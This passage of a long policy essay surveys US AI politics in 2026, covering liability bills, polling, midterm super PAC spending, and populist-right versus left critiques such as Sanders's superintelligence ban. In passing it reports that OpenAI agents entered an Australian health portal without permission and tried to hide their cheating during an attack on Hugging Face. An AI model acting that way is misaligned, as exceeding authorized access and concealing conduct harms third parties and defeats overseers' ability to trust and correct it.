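Intent is the main obstacle, because the present law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The agent may have entered the Medicare portal without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to, and the agent itself can't stand trial. Ohm warned that laws written for human hackers may fail for this reason. Hawley's bill is meant to fill the gap by making liability depend on what the developer should have known. OpenAI could reply that an isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard,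 and that in June nobody had yet seen the attack on Hugging Face. That defense would be much weaker for a breach in August. Judges are also reluctant to send people to prison for failing to notice a danger. For civil cases, Ohm recommended strict liability, under which Australia would not have to prove carelessness.

The harm happened abroad, but the hacking law may still apply. It covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, and it allows foreign governments to sue. Australia would still have to show that the use of its health system's portal has that effect. An American prosecutor might also see little reason to charge a leading American company over minor damage in another country. Australia could apply its own law instead, but it might struggle to enforce a judgment against a company whose staff and servers are mostly elsewhere.

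Neither answer deals directly with the three months of silence. The four layers don't require anyone to notify victims, and neither do the reported terms of Hawley's bill, which might even encourage a company to keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled a House bill that comes closer, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make leading developers report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An American official would still have to decide whether to tell Australia.

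The commitment and the bill could work together. If an auditor had warned OpenAI in May that its test environment leaked, Australia's lawyers could use the report to show that the company knew. A clean report would help OpenAI's defense. But companies facing lawsuits might ask their auditors to put as little as possible in writing, so Congress would have to specify what an audit must record.

### The bills and the White House by December 2026

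More proposals followed the hearing. On October 7 Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party is a person or organization that never dealt with the developer, like the Australian health system. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had already proposed federal standards to help organizations identify every AI agent on their networks and cut off suspicious ones.

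By early December, Congress had enacted neither these measures nor Hawley's two bills. All of them lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Democrats will then control both chambers, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship and his power to call hearings. He may still have more influence than before, because a bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support.

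The administration still prefers voluntary measures and light regulation. Trump could veto a liability law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Vance left more room for compromise in September, when he asked for rules that Congress and the White House could agree on. He has not endorsed Hawley's bill, although making AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause would be one way to act on his own complaint.

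## What voters think, and what the November 2026 elections showed

The conservatives who want public control of AI say that ordinary Republicans agree with them. Polls mostly support this, at least on the general question of regulation. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. But many Republicans have had the opposite worry. In a 2023 Pew survey about generative AI, 39 percent of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought regulation would go too far, according to Governing (2023).

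### Opinion by party since 2025

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about half of each party felt more concerned than excited. Surveys in 2026 asked different questions and found a gap between the parties. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives. Another 2026 survey, covered by ScienceBlog, asked people to judge what the government had done so far.

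| Opinion | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | ScienceBlog, 2026 | 53% | 77% |
| AI is developing too quickly in the US | Labow, September 2026 | 54% | 76% |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 61% | 74% |

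At least half of Republicans gave the cautious answer each time, but these figures don't show them moving toward the populists. Democrats account for most of the change between 2025 and 2026. Part of that may be ordinary partisanship, since a Democrat who says the government has done too little is also criticizing Trump. Still, overall support for regulation has grown. Navigator found that 66 percent of all adults wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025.

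About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control and to protect American workers, with little difference between the parties. Hawley could cite that result, but similar shares of Republicans and Democrats also agreed that promoting innovation is important, which Cruz and Sacks say they are doing. People can easily support both aims when a question doesn't ask them to give anything up.

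Questions about particular rules are more useful. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors tighter rules, asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, and 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported it, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* In another of the institute's surveys, of 1,007 likely voters, 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats agreed that the industry needs guardrails, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. The review question comes close to what the signers of the May letter asked Trump for, but its wording leaves unclear whether officials could refuse a model, so supporters of either testing or approval could say yes.

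None of these questions mentions the states, so the answers don't settle the argument over preemption.

### Trust in companies and in Washington

Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans that the government will regulate AI effectively, a shift that populists, whose complaint is about trust, might not expect. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, and repeated two questions from 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which counts people who lean toward a party with its members, reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. The obvious explanation is that Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys.

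Confidence in the companies changed in the same way, but by less. The share of Republicans who doubted that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 59 to 65 percent. Republicans became slightly less suspicious of the companies while Hawley and Bannon were attacking them. The executives' alliance with Trump may have reassured some of his voters, though the survey can't show that.

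Republicans still distrust the government more than they distrust the companies, by eight points. That is closer to Maginnis's position than to Kremer's. They may still want rules, because a person can doubt that officials will do a job well and want them to try anyway. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, ahead of a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33 percent and AI companies with 21 percent. Many Americans would evidently trust experts to regulate AI, despite Hawley's line that a country governed by experts is not a republic. Navigator's figures are for all adults, though, and Republicans may differ.

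The wording of these questions matters a good deal. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey in which 61 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in the government came eleven months later. Opinion may have soured by then. But the March survey also asked about the European Union and China, as Pew Research Center (2025) notes, and conservatives may rate the United States more favorably when comparing it with them than when thinking about a federal agency. Only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union on AI, compared with 54 percent of Democrats.

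A Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found the same division. Six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently, and six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. On this question most Republican voters agree with the national conservatives rather than with Leo XIV, who wants international institutions.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted.

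### Differences among conservatives

Hawley's religious argument, his defense of manual work and his bills on children appeal to different people. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), which covers about 79,500 voters, helps estimate how many there are. White evangelicals made up 17 percent of the electorate, and 82 percent of them voted Republican, which comes to about 14 percent of all voters. Republican candidates won roughly 44 percent of the vote in the poll, so about a third of their supporters were white evangelicals. By the same calculation, white voters without a college degree made up about half of the Republican vote, and people aged 45 or older made up nearly four fifths.

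These figures measure the size of each audience, not its opinions. A white evangelical may vote Republican because of abortion and never have heard the argument from dominion. Navigator's results suggest where the divisions could lie, although they cover all parties. Among mothers, 46 percent were anxious about AI and 21 percent were hopeful, while among fathers, 29 percent were anxious and 37 percent were hopeful. If Republican parents are similar, mothers are more receptive to the GUARD Act than fathers. Of the groups Navigator singled out by education, college-educated women were the most anxious, at 51 percent, which does not fit the idea of a revolt by people without degrees. People who use AI often were more hopeful than anxious, so some of the hostility could fade as more people use it. Even so, 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation.

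A poll also can't show whether an argument about God, China or children produced an opinion, because respondents have heard many arguments. Researchers can find out by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers afterward. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did this for the environment in 2013. A message that presented pollution as the contamination of something pure largely closed the usual gap between conservatives' and liberals' views, while a message about preventing harm left it in place. Hawley's language of human dignity might likewise persuade conservatives who are unmoved by talk of risk. But people can see and smell pollution, so the effect might not carry over to AI.

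### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls on how much AI mattered to voters around the November 2026 elections produced figures from 1 percent to 56 percent, depending on the question. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an October NBC poll, 3 percent called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Navigator found that 21 percent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7 percent in December 2025. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI was a crucial or major factor in their vote, the figure Gage cites.

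All of these can be true, because they measure different things. Suppose a woman in Ohio votes mainly on the cost of living, is angry about her electricity bill and blames a data center for it. She would name the cost of living as her most important issue but call data centers a major factor when asked to rate them separately, so she would count toward the 56 percent but not the 3 percent. There were probably many voters like her, since 84 percent of registered voters in a Pew survey before the election called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

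News organizations also describe the exit poll question differently. Gage says it was about "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both write "AI data centers". If voters heard the second wording, they were rating buildings, not AI models. Under either wording, voters weren't asked which side they were on, so a construction worker who wanted a data center built could also have called the issue a major factor.

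Most voters disagreed with that worker. CBS found that large majorities, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate state, opposed a data center in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This is probably the most useful finding for judging the populists' strength. Republican voters share the grievance, but in November it seldom outweighed their party loyalty.

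Buchanan's respondents were more hostile when he asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, placing AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the same discussion that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt the world was "less and less in their control". This feeling is close to the populist argument, but Mamo heard it from voters Democrats were trying to win.

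### What the political groups spent

Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million for and against candidates by November 6, according to federal filings that Gage cites from Transformer's tracker. The total may have grown, since further reports were due on December 3. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the often-quoted figure of $250 million, which also includes the cryptocurrency industry's groups.

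Groups allied with the tech right, which oppose regulation, spent $27.9 million of the total, while groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The main group opposing regulation, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

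Some of the money for stricter rules also came from an AI company. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, whose network supported Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Their backers include teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors. Gage found no super PAC spending by the MAGA populists. Bannon, Kremer and their allies, including Humans First, had voters and broadcasts but no comparable fund to reward Republicans who agreed with them.

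### Who won

Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races and lost all three. It spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, $3.2 million according to the filings or $4.8 million according to press reports. Three Senate candidates backed by the Alliance for a Better Future, which Littlejohn advises, also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

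But Public First's own Republicans did badly. The table counts the candidates whom Gage names, leaving out the industry side's wins in safe seats.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by groups allied with the tech right | 0 of 6 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Backed by Public First's network | 1 of 5 won | 4 of 4 won |

Party predicted the outcomes better than funding did. Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose gives the right result for 15 of the 16 candidates, all but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. A prediction based on funding, with the safety side's candidates winning, is right for only 11 of the 16. The clearest example is Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the industry's network, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First's.

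Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and ABC News had them gaining seven Senate seats by the morning after the vote. A group that spends against Republicans will look powerful in such a year. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim that all 11 of their targets lost, but that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans. The defeat of the tenth, Democrat Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to attribute to the national swing.

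A calculation in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has the same problem. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of publication were boosters. That would suggest that supporting AI hurt them if boosters had lost more often than other Republicans in equally close districts. But if most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers will be too. Most probably are boosters on data centers, where Newsweek's ratings averaged 3.64 out of 5 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

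Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long held (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But the NBC exit poll had Democrats ahead on every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026). Voters who had already decided to vote against Republicans may simply have preferred Democrats on data centers, as they did on most other issues.

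South Carolina is the best case that AI itself affected a result, because Republicans seldom lose there. Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". But Newsweek describes Andrews's advertisements as accusing Graham of obeying Trump and promoting his data center instead of bringing down the cost of living. Voters could have been responding to the message about Trump, prices or the data center.

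There is some evidence that campaigning on data centers didn't help Democrats. Those who featured the issue prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse whatever they said.

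The results give Republicans in Congress little reason to break with Trump over AI. Most of the Republicans supported by a safety group lost, and most Republican voters who opposed data centers stayed with the party. Primaries could be different, because Republican voters can punish a candidate for siding with the AI companies without helping a Democrat.

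## Comparison with left-wing critiques

Once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, a conservative who wants an AI law will need votes from people who disagree with him about taxes, unions and much else. Left-wing critics share many of the populists' complaints about AI executives, but they disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is and whether the country needs new laws for it.

### The ban on superintelligence

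On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office had announced the bill three weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In that announcement, Sanders said that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide the future of humanity, and Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

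Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines this as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

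Companies would have to pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The May letter from Trump's allies asked for approval before release, but this bill would let the government stop a model before anyone built it.

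The first definition is very broad. Models already on sale match trained people at translation, programming and many professional exams, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack, so they would probably count as able to deceive humans. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI, but the department would need much narrower definitions to keep that promise.

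Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something stronger. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Leading Democrats have been more cautious. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines, and only one answered directly (Axios, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants American AI to be the best in the world, with safeguards like those for aircraft (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

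### Public ownership

In June, Sanders had introduced a bill for the strongest form of public control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in their own stock, which a public fund would hold. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

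Sanders justifies his bill by saying that tens of millions of people did the creative work behind AI, and that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Hawley's data bill starts from the same fact, but it treats the material as private property and lets each owner sue. Under Hawley's bill, someone whose forum posts were used to train a model could claim $1,000 from the developer. Sanders's bill would pay that person a yearly dividend of about the same size, and would pay the same dividend to people who had never written anything online.

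The dividend would pay out 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. That is far less than a basic income of $1,000 a month, which would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and need a fund of about $82 trillion. Sanders hopes that growth in the companies' value could eventually guarantee everyone a decent standard of living.

His two bills are in tension. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect more powerful systems, so a pause on advanced development would probably reduce the fund's value. Citizens who relied on the dividend would also have a reason to oppose a pause. A falling share price could sway a commission that owned half the industry, as it swayed Trump in Nvidia's case.

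Public shareholding also has some appeal on the right. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But a government can own shares to make money without trying to slow AI development.

### Using the laws that exist

Progressives who work on antitrust are much less alarmed about superintelligence. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, described the reaction to the industry's warnings in September as "mass panic". Wimbish and Dayen suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because they were burning through investors' money. To them, Amodei's suggestion that the biggest companies be free to coordinate looked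 like permission to form a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argues that officials already have plenty of laws to use against AI companies and should use them. NPR interviewed her about this in October (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). One of her examples, according to Wright (2026) in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, is a 1934 Supreme Court decision against a "race to the bottom". The decision is apparently *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Brother*, about a company that hid pennies in some of its penny candies, so that children were gambling when they bought one. Rival manufacturers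 thought the practice wrong but lost business if they didn't copy it. The Court held that the commission could ban it as an unfair method of competition. An AI developer that skips safety tests puts similar pressure on its careful rivals.

The comparison is good, but a law only works if someone enforces it. Under Trump, the commission has been preparing to argue that federal law overrides state AI laws, which is nearly the opposite of what Khan wants. Antitrust enforcement also works best against practices that officials can observe and forbid. A lawsuit would come too late if Sanders is right that the next model might escape control. But if Wimbish and Dayen are right that the alarm is overdone, Sanders is proposing a huge department for a problem that ordinary enforcement could handle.

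### Discrimination and work

Another left-wing critique concerns harm that AI already does to particular groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. They reported in 2018 that the programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Critics who draw on such findings worry about software that screens tenants, ranks job applicants or helps police identify suspects. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 that would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and require independent audits of algorithms before and after companies use them.

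Unions want workers to have a say in how employers use AI. The Hollywood writers' contract of 2023, won after a five-month strike, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI. A contract like this binds companies without a statute or an agency, but it protects only workers whose union is strong enough to strike. Sanders also introduced a bill in 2024 that would cut the standard working week to 32 hours with no loss of pay, so that workers gain free time when machines make them more productive.

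### Five questions for both sides

The table compares the main positions. Neither side is unanimous, and few people hold every view in their column.

| | Populist right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | Unelected executives make decisions that belong to citizens and parents. | A few owners take the power and profits while workers and minorities bear the harm. |
| Why is it wrong? | God gave all people equal worth, and nobody may rule them without consent. | AI depends on everyone's work, and people deserve equal treatment and a share of power. |
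| Who should decide? | Voters, through Congress, the states and juries, and parents for their own children. | Congress, federal agencies and unions, with public shareholders for Sanders. |
| By what means? | Lawsuits, age limits, rights over data, and government testing or approval. | A ban on superintelligence, antitrust and civil rights law, union contracts, and public ownership. |
| What would satisfy them? | Companies that answer in court, and families that live by their own work. | Controllable systems, shared profits, real competition, and no discrimination. |

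Hawley and Sanders agree most in their criticism of AI executives. Both call them unelected rulers, and much of what each says against them could have come from the other. Their goals differ more than their speeches suggest. Suppose a safe, publicly owned AI did nearly all the work and paid every family a comfortable income. Sanders would have most of what he asks for, but Hawley would object that people had become dependents of the state. Suppose instead that everyone kept a job and children were safe, but five men owned all the AI companies. Hawley would still want the owners to be accountable in court, while Sanders would think the main injustice remained.

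### Where they agree

Both sides want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. Hawley wrote his liability bills with Democrats, and liability appeals to both sides because it doesn't require them to agree on a regulator. Conservatives can support it as a way for a jury of citizens to hold a rich man responsible, and progressives as a way for a worker to get compensation from a corporation. Protecting children also has support from both parties, and the Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act.

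Both also oppose data centers, though partly for different reasons. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the Senate in March 2026, would stop new construction until Congress enacted a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The moratorium would be a way to force Congress to act on AI. Hawley's GRID Act addresses the data centers themselves and would let a company build once it supplies its own electricity. It would do more than Sanders's bill for a resident who only wants lower electricity bills, but less for someone who fears the models.

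Concern about surveillance may bring in other allies. Casar has been planning to work with libertarian Republicans on the issue now that Democrats have won the House, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Hawley's investigation of license plate cameras would give them a starting point.

### Incomes and unions

The two sides disagree about what people should get if AI takes their jobs. Hawley rejects a basic income because he thinks it would replace a worker's independence with a government check. Sanders describes his dividend as the return on property that the public owns. The distinction matters to some conservatives. Alaska, a Republican state, has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and few Alaskans regard it as welfare. But the Alaska payment supplements wages, and a dividend large enough to live on would raise Hawley's objection again.

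Hawley is closer to the left on unions than most Republicans. In 2025 he and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill to make employers bargain quickly with newly formed unions. Many of his allies would not join him, and one conservative critic had already accused him of using the fear of transhumanism to promote union interests. Unions also take positions outside the workplace that social conservatives dislike. For example, the president of the American Federation of Teachers can support a rule on chatbots while opposing Hawley's voters on nearly everything about schools.

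### Two kinds of bias

Both sides complain that AI systems are biased, but many conservatives mean political bias, while civil rights groups mean unequal treatment of people by race, sex, age or disability. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in pictures.

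Suppose a hiring program recommends 60 of every 100 men who apply and 42 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that federal guidelines have long treated as a warning sign. A civil rights lawyer would ask the employer to show that the program measures something the job requires, or to change it. Trump warned in his December 2025 order on state AI laws that Colorado's discrimination law might "force AI models to produce false results" by equalizing outcomes. That objection has merit if the program accurately predicts who will do the job well, but if it was trained on the decisions of a manager who seldom hired women, leaving it unchanged preserves his prejudice.

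The left and right could both vote for bias audits and then disagree about what the auditors should look for. A narrower rule, such as the right to human review in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, might avoid this dispute. It would help a woman whom a program rejected unfairly, whether the program was biased against her sex or her politics.

### Agencies, states and families

National conservatives would find a cabinet department hard to accept, because their statement of principles calls for far fewer federal officials. The populists' own demands bring them closer to the progressives, since Hawley's 2023 licensing plan and the May letter would both need a government office to carry them out. Progressives also face a problem, because Trump would choose the first secretary of their proposed department, and most Democrats have little confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively.

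The left has also defended state laws. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Markey and Sanders opposed the moratorium in 2025 alongside union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and Greene. Progressives usually value a California law because it protects people while Congress does nothing, whereas some conservatives also value state power for its own sake, even when a state chooses weak rules.

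The two sides also disagree about parental authority. Many conservatives see parents' rights as a reason to support accounts that let parents read what their children tell a chatbot. Progressives may worry about a gay teenager who asks a chatbot something he is afraid to ask at home. Neither side can dismiss the other's concern, because some parents who read those messages would save their child's life and others would throw the child out.

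### Governor Moore on dominion

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, used the language of the religious right in an Axios interview in late November 2026. Asked why so many people hate AI, he said he thought about it "almost in biblical terms". He cited Genesis 1 and said God gave dominion "to humanity, not to robots, not to agents", according to The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026). Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a leader of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, had made nearly the same point in September, telling an audience that "God gave us dominion over this planet".

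Evidently, more than one party uses the verse. Moore draws a similar lesson from it, that humans must stay in charge, and he does not oppose the technology. Maryland uses AI to enroll children in a summer food program, and he wants the guardrails around such uses to be "human-led and human-driven". This fits the argument from dominion well, since officials can correct an enrollment program.

But Moore's argument relies less on religion than Hawley's. He used Genesis to explain why people are afraid, but did not derive a law from it. He didn't mention transhumanism or a national covenant, and he told Axios that the issue is "man versus machine", not the United States against China. When he proposed rules for Maryland in September, he used language an atheist could accept, speaking of residents' "rights, privacy, and dignity" (Wood, 2026, *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading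 into national debate*).

Moore blamed the trouble on greed. He said that the people who should be protecting the public "are also the ones who are profiting" (Curi (2026), in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*). He also accused the White House of discouraging states from acting, a complaint that Republican governors have made in milder terms. Politicians in both parties can therefore appeal to human dominion, but the claim that AI developers follow a rival religion remains mostly conservative. One governor's remarks can't show how many Democrats think this way, and Moore may be running for president, which would give him a reason to appeal to religious voters.

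### Charges of insincerity

The left's usual charge is that right-wing populists attack billionaires and then vote in their favor. The Nation (2025) noted that Trump had sometimes campaigned as an economic populist but sided with the AI companies once in office. Hawley is open to the charge too, because he warned in May 2025 against cutting Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and then voted in July for the budget law that cut it. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacks both partners from the far left, accusing Sanders and the union leaders of giving legitimacy to "the fascist right" and diverting workers' anger away from the political establishment.

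Some conservatives suspect that the left is using safety as a pretext to control speech. Jordan Schachtel, for example, described Humans First as a left-wing censorship project. Sanders and Casar's summary contains no rule about political opinions, which counts against the charge, but an official could still stretch a ban on systems that "deceive humans" to cover a chatbot that disputes the government's account of an epidemic. Not every conservative shares this suspicion. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an advocate of limited government was surprised to find that he and Sanders were raising the same alarm.

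Some critics on each side distrust AI companies' warnings more than they distrust each other's. Two days after Wimbish and Dayen's article appeared, the conservative columnist Ann Coulter argued in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026) that AI companies benefit from alarmism.

Politicians on both sides have risked support over their position on AI, which is some evidence that they mean it. Hawley and Kremer oppose a president their supporters love, and Sanders angered part of the left by appearing with people who helped Trump contest the 2020 election. Their sincerity about AI doesn't show that they are sincere about workers in general. Sincerity also matters less for a statute than for a promise, because a court can enforce a liability law whatever its sponsors privately wanted.

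### From Sanders to Bannon

Bannon has said that technology executives "unite the populist left and right" (quoted in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*). On September 15, 2026, he and Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the Pro-Human declaration in March, organized the event. Sanders said that regulating AI is "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

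Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. The gap is a little narrower than it sounded, because the Sanders–Casar bill also includes export controls. But Sanders would use them to help stop superintelligence everywhere, and his treaty would require working with a government that Bannon wants to isolate.

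The alliance's successes in Congress have been in blocking legislation. It helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 and a second attempt that December. Its members could oppose the moratorium for different reasons, Bannon because of transhumanism, a union leader because of jobs and a governor because of federalism. To pass a law, they would have to agree on who enforces it, whom it covers and whether states may set stricter rules.

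By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the alliance's main proposals. The bills with the most bipartisan support came instead from Hawley and Democrats well to the right of Sanders, such as Blumenthal, Durbin and Warner. When the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the May letter to Trump, said its sponsors "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Few Republican senators are likely to endorse a ban that a conservative AI safety campaigner won't support.

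A bill supported by Hickenlooper and endorsed by Trump shows what a broader majority can agree on. It would speed up permits for energy projects and make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating it. The bill adopts the principle, shared by Hawley and many progressives, that companies should pay their own costs, but it is also meant to get more energy projects built. It does not address who controls AI models.

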